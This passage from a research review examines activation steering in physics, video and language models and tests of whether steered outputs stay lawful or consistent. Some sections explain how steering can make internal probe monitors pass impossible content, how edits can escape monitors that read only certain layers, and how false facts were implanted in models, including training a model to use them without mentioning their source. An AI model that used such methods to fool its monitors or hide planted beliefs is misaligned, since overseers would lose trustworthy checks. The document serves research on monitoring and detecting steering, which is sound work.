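Particle physics offers outputs that are easier to measure. ShellFlow generates the particles produced by proton collisions, after training on real data from the Large Hadron Collider. Some collisions produce a Z boson, which can decay into two muons. The mass of the pair follows from the muons' energies and the angle θ between them:

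m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

In *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues looked for a vector that would change the Z boson's mass without changing the rest of the mass spectrum. Difference-of-means vectors changed the spectrum in ways the researchers could not interpret physically, so they built a vector from gradients, which measure how the pair's mass responds to small changes in the activations. This vector moved the fitted mass from about 91 gigaelectronvolts to values between 62 and 131. Random vectors of the same length left it between 89 and 92 and disturbed the rest of the spectrum more.

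ShellFlow's encoding of particles enforces the relation E² = p² + m² between energy, momentum and mass, so checking that relation cannot detect bad steering. The muons' momenta are somewhat more informative. When a slow-moving Z boson decays, each muon should have energy equal to about half the boson's mass, and the peak in the muons' sideways momentum did move with half the steered mass. But the same momenta also determine the pair's mass, so the result mainly shows that steering changed the muons' energies rather than the angle between them.

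The width of the Z peak is a clearer sign that something went wrong. If steering had multiplied the mass of every pair by the same factor, the width would have changed by that factor too, and the peak would have narrowed when the mass fell. Instead, the peak broadened whether steering raised or lowered the mass. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues attribute this to different muon pairs responding by different amounts. The average mass was almost exactly what they predicted, so checking the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

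### Video models and their internal readouts

Claims to have steered a video model's physics cover different kinds of experiment, and some of the models produce no video. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) used VideoMAE, a network that turns videos into activations. Alam trained a linear classifier, or probe, to distinguish possible scenes from impossible ones, such as one object passing through another. The probe was 70.1% accurate at the best layer. Alam then used its weight vector for steering. Half the test videos were possible and half impossible, but the probe classified all of them as impossible at a steering strength of 5 and all of them as possible at −5.

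This result follows almost directly from the method. If the probe's score is w·h + b, adding αw/‖w‖ to h raises the score by α‖w‖ whatever the video shows. The probe reads the fifth layer, so pushes after that layer cannot change its answer. Alam observed this but took it as evidence that the representation of physics is localised at the fifth layer.

The experiment does show a weakness of internal detectors. If a monitor used a probe like this to look for impossible scenes, a steering vector could make the probe pass all of them without changing any frames. A check on the finished frames would still work, because it does not depend on the altered activations.

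*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment, again on an internal readout. The researchers steered videos with eight directions of motion towards a single direction, and measured the result with a probe they had not used to construct the push. Steering with about 20 probe directions reduced the average error to about 12 degrees, while steering with one to five left it above 50 degrees. If steering did nothing, a perfect probe's readings would be 90 degrees from the target on average. Using a held-out probe makes the result less circular, but it doesn't show whether a generated video would obey the laws of motion.

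Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, generated video with three open models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They chose clips in which a ball rolled left without steering, then moved the activations towards a "rolling right" direction during the early, noisy part of generation. In all three models, this reversed the ball's direction more often than a written instruction did, which worked on 30% of clips for Wan, 4% for Open-Sora and 1.7% for CogVideoX. Steering towards "rolling left" never reversed the ball's direction.

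Kneifl and colleagues counted reversals but did not score whether the new clips were physically plausible. A simple test is whether the ball rolls without slipping, which requires its speed to equal its radius times its rate of spin. A ball that moved right while spinning as if rolling left would fail this test, but the experiment would count it as a success. Direction is also easy to steer without breaking physical laws, because the mirror image of a rolling ball is another rolling ball. Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other quantities, and a single vector applied to every token did not work.

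*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) comes closest to measuring plausibility in generated video. The researchers corrupted one transformer block at a time throughout generation and compared each video with an uncorrupted one made from the same starting noise. They scored plausibility using probes trained to separate plausible from implausible videos. The shared noise makes the uncorrupted video a good baseline, but the probes don't test physical laws directly. A lower score could mean that an object vanished, or only that the video looked unlike the probes' training videos.

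None of these video studies tested whether steered frames obey a conservation law. The Mountain Car experiment comes closest to showing a visible violation, with a car that seems to be in several places at once, but that judgement also came from looking at the frames.

### Comparing the tests

The studies differ mainly in whether the steered output could have failed the test.

| Study | What they steered | Test | Baseline | Result |
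|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and colleagues | Vortices, diffusion and speed in Walrus | Inspection of images | Unsteered flow | Plausible at low strength, distorted at high strength |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | Cyclone strength in GraphCast | Mass, hydrostatic balance, wind balance | Forecast with γ = 0 | Largely lawful at moderate strength, runaway storm at γ = 0.5 |
| Gu and Last | Convection and spin in GraphCast | Pressure error against ERA5 | Unsteered forecast, matched features, simple correction | Only the spin feature helped without hindsight |
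| Urquía-Calderón and colleagues | Z boson mass in ShellFlow | Muon momentum, shape of the peak | Unsteered events, random vectors | Mass and momentum moved together, peak broadened |
| Kneifl and colleagues | Rolling direction in three video models | Direction of motion | Opposite push, written instruction | Ball reversed |
| Alam | Plausibility direction in VideoMAE | Internal probe | Unsteered activations | Probe score moved to either extreme |

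MacMillan and Ouellette come closest to testing an invariant as a detector, but their data are too limited to estimate its error rate. They have only one clearly broken forecast of Ida, so the detection rate could only be 0 or 100%. Estimating it would take many storms steered to strengths near the point of failure, and an independent way to decide which forecasts had failed. Unsteered forecasts of equally strong storms would give the false-alarm rate.

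The link between broken physical laws and abnormal activations is also untested in Walrus and GraphCast, because none of the steering studies on them measured how far the activations had moved from normal ones. GraphCast would be a good place to start, because multiplying feature 3243 by 1.5 may keep it within the range it reaches in strong natural storms at first, then push it beyond that range as the hurricane grows. The feature's value is only a crude measure of abnormality, but plotting it against the residuals at each step would show whether the forecast starts to break the laws when the feature leaves its normal range.

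## Logical and numerical consistency in steered language models

For a language model, the closest equivalent to checking total mass or energy is checking whether its answers to different questions fit together. For example, the probabilities it gives to a statement and its negation should add up to one. Such a check usually takes at least two prompts, much as a symmetry check takes two runs.

### Rules that paired prompts can test

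| Rule | Formula | Example of linked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Is the bridge open? Is the bridge not open? |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | Will it rain and snow? Will it rain? |
| Total probability | P(X) = P(Z)P(X given Z) + P(not Z)P(X given not Z) | Will the plant close? Is the source careful? Will the plant close if it is, or if it isn't? |
| Transitivity | If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are at least ½, P(A over C) is at least the larger of them | Three choices between two options each |
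| Rewording and order | P(answer) is the same for both versions | The same question with its options swapped |
| Arithmetic | a × b = b × a | What is 17 × 24? What is 24 × 17? |

Each question needs its own conversation, because a model that can see its first answer can make the second one fit.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests the total-probability rule with invented news reports. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. From the sources' track records, the correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

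0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Suppose a steered model gives all the numbers on the left correctly, but answers 0.40 when someone asks directly whether the plant will close. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here the residual is

ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.307/0.693) ≈ 0.41

Computing it does not require knowing whether the plant closed, or even the correct probability. But as with a symmetry check, a model can pass by being consistently wrong. If it answers 418 to both multiplications in the table, it passes the test of order, and finding the error requires calculating the product.

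*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) defines a negation violation as max(0, P(A) + P(not A) − 1), which penalizes only totals above one. This suits questions about whether some premises prove a conclusion, since they may prove neither it nor its negation. The bridge, however, must be either open or not open, and a model could give 10% to each and have a violation of zero. With the absolute difference, |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|, the violation would be 0.8.

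Whether steering breaks the negation rule depends on what the vector changes. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to a statement and 30% to its negation, and the vector adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "yes". The probabilities become 86% and 54%, which add up to 140%. If the vector instead raises the model's confidence in the statement, the log-odds rise by 1 for the statement and fall by 1 for the negation. The probabilities become 86% and 14%, which still add up to 100%, so the check passes.

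*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* supports the second picture. It treats steering as a constant shift in the log-odds that a language model initially gives to a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. Predictions based on this theory correlated at 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. The answer matching the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a general bias towards "yes" would not explain the results. If steering only changed this prior belief, the steered model would obey every law of probability, like the pendulum on its new orbit.

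### Contradictions without steering

The simulations used to train a fluid network obey the conservation laws, apart from numerical error, but a language model is trained on text by people who disagree with one another, and on novels, propaganda and scams. To predict such text well, it has to continue a liar's story with more lies, so a false sentence can be a correct prediction. Two witnesses in a story may also contradict each other without any fault in the model. A checker therefore has to establish who is speaking and what is supposed to be true before it counts a contradiction. Even then, training a model to predict the next token of one document at a time does not directly penalise it for giving incompatible answers in separate conversations.

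Unsteered models also give logically inconsistent answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, 480 pairs of questions about whether a label did or did not apply to a text. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to one, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average. In 196 pairs, the model rejected both the statement and its negation. These figures come from the probabilities of the answer's first token. When the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers, the average error was 0.122. Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities instead of text, was off by 0.064, about five times what the variation between repeated calls would explain. A comparison before and after steering must therefore use the same method to obtain the probabilities, or the change of method could look like an effect of the steering vector.

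Stronger models do better on a harder rule, the law of total probability. Potash tested seven models on it, and the average size of the residual ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Claude Opus 5.5 second best at 0.12. For the best two, the average residual is equivalent to less than 2 percentage points. Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because when two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong.

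Potash also separated lasting inconsistency from the effects of wording by asking some questions in three versions. If σ² is the variance of the residual between versions, an average over three versions still contains σ²/3 of noise, so

(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual over three wordings)² − σ²/3

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, but their persistent residuals were 0.11 and 0.28, respectively. Given the uncertainty, GLM's persistent residual could be zero, so its disagreements came mostly from wording. A monitor could reduce GLM's disagreements by averaging over paraphrases, but Gemini's would remain.

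Even without steering, models break some rules much more often than others. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five somewhat older models in English. Three never broke the conjunction rule, and the other two broke it in 5% and 10% of cases. But all five failed between 28% and 33% of tests of a dose-response rule, which requires the stated probability to move in one direction as a dose increases. A single dose-response error after steering would therefore mean little, but a single conjunction error would be informative for the three models that made none in these tests.

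Language models violate transitivity even without steering. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the rule in the table requires it to prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations beyond sampling noise for every combination of model and dataset. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which covers 20 models, circular preferences were rarer in more capable models on one set of questions (a correlation of −0.67). They were more common in models that strongly favoured an answer because of its position. If steering increased that bias, it could produce circular preferences without changing what the model valued. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds a related test, in which introducing a clearly worse third option should not change the odds between the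 first two.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how much more the same finding shifts a model's stated belief when it comes first than when it comes later. If the model's use of evidence were consistent, there would be no difference.

The baseline rate of inconsistency is above zero even when beliefs are read from a model's activations instead of its answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate a model's probabilities for related statements and checked four inequalities to a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. At most 0.206% of pairs satisfied all four in any combination of model and subject.

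### A bell curve that should keep its width

The bell-curve experiment in *The Shape of Beliefs* provides the nearest thing to a conserved quantity in a language model. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over those numbers. After about 100 numbers, that distribution closely matched the one used to generate the list.

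They then collected activations for lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The average activations for each mean lay along a curve. To move a prediction from a mean of 300 to 500, they added half the vector from the average activation at 300 to the one at 700. This straight-line push made the bell curve too wide. Steering along a spline through the averages kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

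The standard deviation plays the part of mass in a sealed box, which stays the same while the flow changes. Every list on the curve has the same spread, and the engineer wants to change only the mean. A program can compute the spread from the output alone:

spread² = sum over n of p(n)(n − mean)²

Steering can change this number, whereas it cannot change the sum of the token probabilities. Steering in a straight line through the weekdays also produced unnatural outputs, but these involved "teleportation" between days, which is harder to measure with a single number.

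The analogy with mass is still loose, because the spread is constant only because the engineer wants to keep it so. Llama can also represent wider and narrower distributions, and lists with a mean of 500 but different spreads gave a second curve.

An unsteered model can also fail the check. When the researchers changed the mean of the numbers in a list from 300 to 700, Llama's predicted mean adapted quickly, but its predicted spread jumped and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value. A wider spread is a sensible response to conflicting evidence, but a monitor that expected a spread of 100 would raise a false alarm.

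Nor does a straight line have to widen the distribution. Averaging the probabilities of the two normal distributions gives two humps and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224. Averaging their log-probabilities gives a different result, because

½[(n − 300)² + (n − 700)²] = (n − 500)² + 200²

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one removes the constant 200², leaving a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation exactly 100. The researchers steered last-layer activations, and the model's token scores depend linearly on these except for a normalisation step. Steering in a straight line could therefore have preserved the spread if the scores had followed perfect parabolas and the normalisation step had not distorted them. The widening reflects how Llama encodes these distributions, and another model might behave differently.

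Correcting the spread afterwards would not be simple either. When the researchers predicted activations for new combinations of mean and spread by adding the separate effects of each, the predictions did not match the real activations. A second vector that narrows the distribution at one mean may therefore not work at another.

### An Othello board that no game could reach

A language model can also represent an impossible state and process it normally. The evidence goes back to 2022, when Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*). Each move places a disc that traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network was given neither the board nor the rules, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

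A probe could recover the colour of each square from the activations, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting illegal moves on the list and legal moves missing from it. They tested 1,000 boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 unreachable ones.

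The probe was nonlinear and the edit took several steps of optimisation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler method. They showed that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With discs labelled this way, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate, and ordinary activation steering, which adds the probe's directions to the activations, was enough to edit the board.

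| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

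The network did no worse on boards that no game can produce. The edited board breaks what this report calls a trajectory constraint, because it does not follow from the moves in the prompt. The predictions still satisfy a state constraint, since they are nearly always legal for the board that the network now represents. A monitor could detect the edit by replaying the moves from the start, but it would find almost nothing wrong if it only compared the predictions with the represented board.

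The likely reason is that the network represents each square separately, so an impossible board consists of familiar parts. Grant and colleagues similarly found a box-shaped region in which coordinates can be recombined safely. The error counts do not show whether the edited activations were close to normal ones.

The network also undid some edits. In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and the new colour lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that several layers build the board representation and several use it, so controlling it may require editing more than one layer. A monitor that inspected only a late layer could miss an edit that the network had already undone.

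Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and found that all of them learned the board's layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one set of rules. These networks used the same board representation across games, and edits based on a probe from one game worked in the other. However, Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often computes the legal moves before it computes the board correctly, so the board representation does not fully explain its predictions. Even so, editing the board representation in 1,000 such positions left an average of only 0.112 errors.

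### Whether a changed belief reaches its consequences

In Othello, the board determines the legal moves, so a successful edit to a model's representation of the board must carry through to the moves it predicts. It is less clear that edits to beliefs expressed in ordinary language carry through to their consequences, and most of the evidence there comes from changing a model's prompt or weights.

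In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to believe whatever appears inside a special tag in its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered 86% of simple questions about facts absent from training as if those facts were true, without mentioning the tag, up from 9%. Harder tests required it to work out what would follow from a fact, or to make a rough estimate that depended on the fact through several steps. The model did nearly as well on these as models trained on documents about a single fact, except for events after its training data ended. It was more likely than those models to abandon the belief when a user pushed back.

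Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare for the false fact as for true ones. This suggests that the model believed the fact rather than only acting as if it did. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, which raised its scores on some tests. They acknowledge that this makes the behavioural scores harder to trust. Training on a physics residual similarly weakened the residual as a check.

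In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. A model that really believed this should also change its safety advice for bakeries and its estimate of what their ovens cost to maintain. Training on many documents that assumed the false fact often produced such related changes. A persuasive prompt did too, but the model abandoned the belief when challenged. Targeted edits to the weights mostly failed to change related answers. Even training on documents could leave a model inconsistent. After being trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

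Tests of targeted edits measure the same problem more narrowly. If an edit changes the president of the United States, the first lady should change but the capital should not, as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) illustrates. *SUIT* (2025) reports that three methods, tested on 100 edits, reached only 19% to 26% accuracy on facts that follow logically from the edit. Two of them scored 100% when the question only used another name for the subject, so a paraphrase check would have missed their logical failures. *ChainEdit* (2025) also calls this kind of logical generalisation the hardest category.

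It can be hard to say which of a model's other beliefs should change when one is steered. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model's belief about sadness also changed its belief about anger. Sadness neither implies anger nor rules it out, so the change could be a reasonable inference or a side effect of overlapping vectors. An entailment test therefore needs facts whose logical relation is known in advance.

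### Before and after steering

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, the closest existing comparison, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models on 11 sets of questions about topics such as wealth-seeking and the use of force. A fourth model scored steered and unsteered answers on 15 qualities, including contradiction. Steered answers contained more contradictions and were more ambiguous. This is direct evidence that steering can reduce consistency, but it concerns contradictions within a single answer, and two answers can be incompatible with each other even if neither contradicts itself.

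Broader evaluations have the same gap. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, most of them forms of activation steering, using 15 measures. These cover fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and truthfulness, but none compares a model's answers to logically related questions.

Other researchers have measured consistency in order to improve it. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. This is a kind of symmetry, since replacing "dogs" with "stones" throughout an argument should not change the verdict. As the steering got stronger, accuracy on factual tasks fell sharply, while accuracy on formal logic often held up better. A steered model could pass a check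 on its logic after losing much of its factual knowledge.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) used steering to make a model give the same factual answers in different languages. Its vectors pushed the model away from the answers it preferred in English, which may have been correct, so the answers could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

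Nobody seems to have steered a model towards an unrelated quality, such as flattery, and measured how its errors on negation, conjunction, total probability or paraphrase changed. The 480 negation pairs of Li, He and Li would be a good place to start, because Qwen's public weights let anyone steer it. An engineer could ask the same questions at several steering strengths and repeat the test with random vectors of equal length. The 95% interval for the unsteered first-token error is 0.270 to 0.316, so an average change of 0.05 would probably be detectable.

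The direction of the error would matter as well as its size. Without steering, Qwen's two first-token probabilities add up to only about 0.74 on average, because it outputs "no" too often. A vector that only made it output "yes" more often could bring the average sum closer to one, making the steered model look more consistent than the original.

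## Loss of coherence and self-correction under steering

A language model steered strongly enough no longer writes statements that could contradict each other, so a consistency check becomes unnecessary. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models with SAE features unrelated to the prompt, such as one for culinary terms on a question about organising closets. Weak steering hardly changed the answers. Stronger steering made them drift towards the feature's topic, which is the intended effect if the engineer wants that topic. The strongest steering produced nonsense or repetition. Features differed so much in sensitivity that McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the strength for each one separately. They also penalised repeated words during generation, so loops may begin at lower strengths in ordinary use.

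Steering can make a model's answers less accurate before its text reads any worse. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to spend less of that working on doubts and repeated checks. With Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels, steering shortened the output by 31% and lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall at the easiest level but fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. The text still read well. A blind judge that saw only solutions with correct answers accepted 83.5% of the steered ones as worked examples for students, compared with 85.0% of the unsteered ones. Hard problems may need some of the checks that steering removes. If so, the lost accuracy is a side effect of successful steering, not a sign of abnormal activations.

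The same model failed more visibly on competition problems, switching into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. A much larger Qwen model reached its length limit in 39% of attempts when the steering vector had twice the norm of the activation.

### Preference and utility

To study the intended effect and the damage separately, *Why Steering Works* uses pairs of fixed answers to the same question. One answer expresses the target concept and the other expresses its opposite, for example praise and complaint in a restaurant review. The analysis assumes that the probability of each answer is a product:

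P(praise) = P(valid answer) × P(positive)

P(complaint) = P(valid answer) × P(negative)

with P(positive) and P(negative) adding up to one. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the validity term, and adding them isolates it. This gives the two measures:

preference log-odds = ln [P(praise) / P(complaint)]

utility log-odds = ln [S / (1 − S)], where S = P(praise) + P(complaint)

Suppose the model assigns the praise a probability of 6% and the complaint 2%. (Real sentences are far less probable.) The preference is ln 3, or 1.1, and the utility is −2.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 2% and 0.1%, the preference rises to 3.0 and the utility falls to −3.8. The missing 5.9 percentage points may have gone to gibberish or to a different, equally good review. Utility depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in the pair, so it is the same in either case.

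The researchers measured both quantities in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, along with ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. As steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, the preference log-odds changed almost linearly at first, then bent and levelled off. Utility generally peaked near zero strength, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then fell and levelled off. Weak steering sometimes raised it. The curves had much the same shapes when the researchers changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector, so they are not specific to activation steering.

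To explain the curves, the paper proposes a "validity decay", which is supposed to measure how well the later layers can process the steered activation:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far it can go before validity drops, and p sets how fast validity drops after that. Positive and negative strengths each have their own values of α₀, L and p. The two curves are then

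preference log-odds = (kα + c) D(α) + b

utility log-odds = c′ D(α) + b′

where k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept and the other letters are constants. For small pushes, D is close to 1 and the preference follows a straight line. For large positive ones, kαD(α) behaves like α^(1−2p). If p is ½, the preference levels off at k√L + b. If p is larger, it falls back towards b, so a strong enough push undoes its own effect on preference.

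The formulas fit the measurements closely, explaining more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But the researchers never measured how far any activation was from the manifold. They assumed that validity falls with that distance and that the distance grows with steering strength, then chose α₀, L and p to match the curves. The utility formula has eight adjustable parameters, enough to fit many smooth humps that level off on both sides.

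A harder test fits the formula on one set of questions and uses it to predict the curve for another. For steering vectors, the utility predictions explained at least 96% of the variation in 17 of 18 cases and 37% in the other. Preference was less predictable, and for a difference-of-means vector for psychopathy in Gemma, the formula did worse than guessing the average.

Even perfect predictions would show only that utility depends on steering strength. Testing the manifold explanation would require measuring each steered activation's distance from normal ones and plotting utility against it. If distance causes the damage, the results for different vectors should fall on roughly one curve, and strong steering that stays near normal activations should reduce utility only slightly. The repair experiments of Luo and colleagues, which recovered fluency by moving steered activations back towards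 normal ones, are better evidence for the explanation than these fits.

### The cylinder account

The same vector at the same strength can work on one prompt and ruin the answer to another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute this to the part of the vector that points in the wrong direction for the prompt at hand. They ran each prompt with and without an instruction to express the concept and subtracted the two activations. The result is the prompt's own axis. Any steering vector then splits into two parts:

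v = (part along the axis) + (part at right angles to it)

Next they removed the perpendicular part in 25 steps, testing a range of steering strengths at each step. The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. A larger model labelled each output as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, and its labels matched a human's on 94% of 102 examples.

When the vector kept its part at right angles to the axis, the concept appeared at lower strengths, but so did corrupted text. Removing that part completely gave the most stable output. Some of this may be due to length, since removing part of a vector shortens it. For example, if the vector is at 60 degrees to the axis, removing the right-angled part halves its length, and halving any steering vector would make both the concept and the corruption appear only at higher strengths. A fairer comparison would match the vectors for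 length, or compare how much text is corrupted at equal success rates.

The "cylinder" is the axis together with a disc of directions around it. Pushing in some sectors of the disc brings the concept out sooner, while pushing in others delays it. Gao and colleagues argue that the axis can't be used to tell which sectors have which effect. In their data, prompts with similar axes were no more likely than others to express the concept at similar strengths (a correlation of −0.034). In a talk on the work, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) therefore concludes that average trends are reliable but outcomes for single prompts are not. A strength chosen from an average curve is still likely to break the output for some prompts.

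The cylinder describes how the output changes around one activation. It does not show whether other prompts produce activations nearby, so it is not a map of the activation manifold. Gao and colleagues present it as a conceptual framework that nobody can verify directly.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* that training examples can put unwanted content into a vector. For ten concepts, they deliberately drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. A vector made from averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of that topic, and its combined score for concept, relevance and fluency fell by 46%. Their method keeps only directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. Its vector had a similarity of 0.07 with the topic, and its score fell by 12%. An engineer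 can therefore remove some unwanted content from a vector without knowing the axis for every prompt.

### Steered states in the attention cache

Long conversations add another risk, because the effects of steering stay in the model's cache of earlier tokens. According to *VERS*, Kang, Liu and colleagues found in *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026) that steering every token makes the output incoherent after a few turns. When Xenos and colleagues kept the cache through 20-turn conversations, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10% with difference-of-means steering, as the model got stuck repeating itself. With their own vectors, the share stayed at about 80%, so long conversations with a steered cache don't always become incoherent.

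The cache alone has a limited effect on later tokens. Information in a transformer passes from lower layers to higher ones, so for a given text, a push at layer 20 cannot change what layer 20 receives at any later token. Only the layers above it mix in shifts from earlier tokens. Suppose there are 20 such layers, and each adds 2% of the average shift among the earlier tokens, always in the same direction. If the engineer steers every token, the shift grows by a factor of 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5, by the last layer, however long the conversation gets. If the engineer steers one token in 25, the tokens in between shift by only about 2% of the push.

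The measurements in *VERS* fit the second case. The method steers only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3 to 5% of tokens. *VERS* ran 789 finished answers through Qwen3-1.7B twice, with the same text but with steering in only one run. For tokens directly after a steered break, the probability typically changed by a factor of 793. Steering could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and 99.1% of their probabilities changed by less than 20%.

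This test holds the text fixed, so it leaves out the other way damage can build up. A repetitive reply stays in the conversation and makes further repetition more likely. The 20-turn experiment does not separate the two routes, but stopping the steering halfway and recomputing the cache from the text could. If the loops continued, the text would be enough to sustain them.

### Models that correct themselves

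McKenzie and colleagues found that a model sometimes recovers while the steering is still on. They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it with a feature for body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability. A separate judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

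Such recoveries were rare. With the steering strength set so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, improved in fewer than 1% of answers. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed cases where a model returned to the subject without saying so. Restarts peaked slightly below the calibrated strength. Beyond that, the text became too repetitive for the model to recover. A line in the prompt telling the model to stop if it went off-topic raised restarts to 31.7% and successful restarts to 14.8%.

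To find features involved in the restarts, the researchers compared prompts paired with their own answers and prompts paired with answers to other questions, which gave 26 features. Setting these to zero cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features that were equally active raised successful restarts to 4.2%, which is within the margin of error. About half of the 26 features were more active when the text was on-topic, and removing either half reduced successful restarts, so they do not look like a simple detector of off-topic text.

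A restart also doesn't require the model to detect anything unusual in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and nearly always improved the answer. In the matching runs, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases and improved the answer in about half of those. So the off-topic words are enough to prompt a restart, and steering makes one less likely.

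The improvement after the restart is harder to explain by the text alone. In steered continuations, relevance averaged 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, and 54.5 in the text that followed a real restart. The on-topic words therefore account for about half of the improvement. The correction itself may provide better context than an ordinary passage, or it may set off some internal compensation.

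The restart phrase is a poor sign of steering in reasoning models, which often write "Wait" without being steered. The five models produced no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. In *VERS*, however, around 40% of the later paragraphs in unsteered answers began with an expression of doubt, and steering removed at least 99% of these. A detector that relied on such phrases would, in that setting, often flag unsteered answers and miss nearly all steered ones.

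### Asking a model whether a concept was injected

A model that could report steering before it wrote anything else would give a much earlier warning. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. One vector was computed by subtracting activations on ordinary text from activations on text in capitals. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something unexpected that seemed related to loudness or shouting. The report came at the start of the answer, before any of the model's own words could have revealed the concept.

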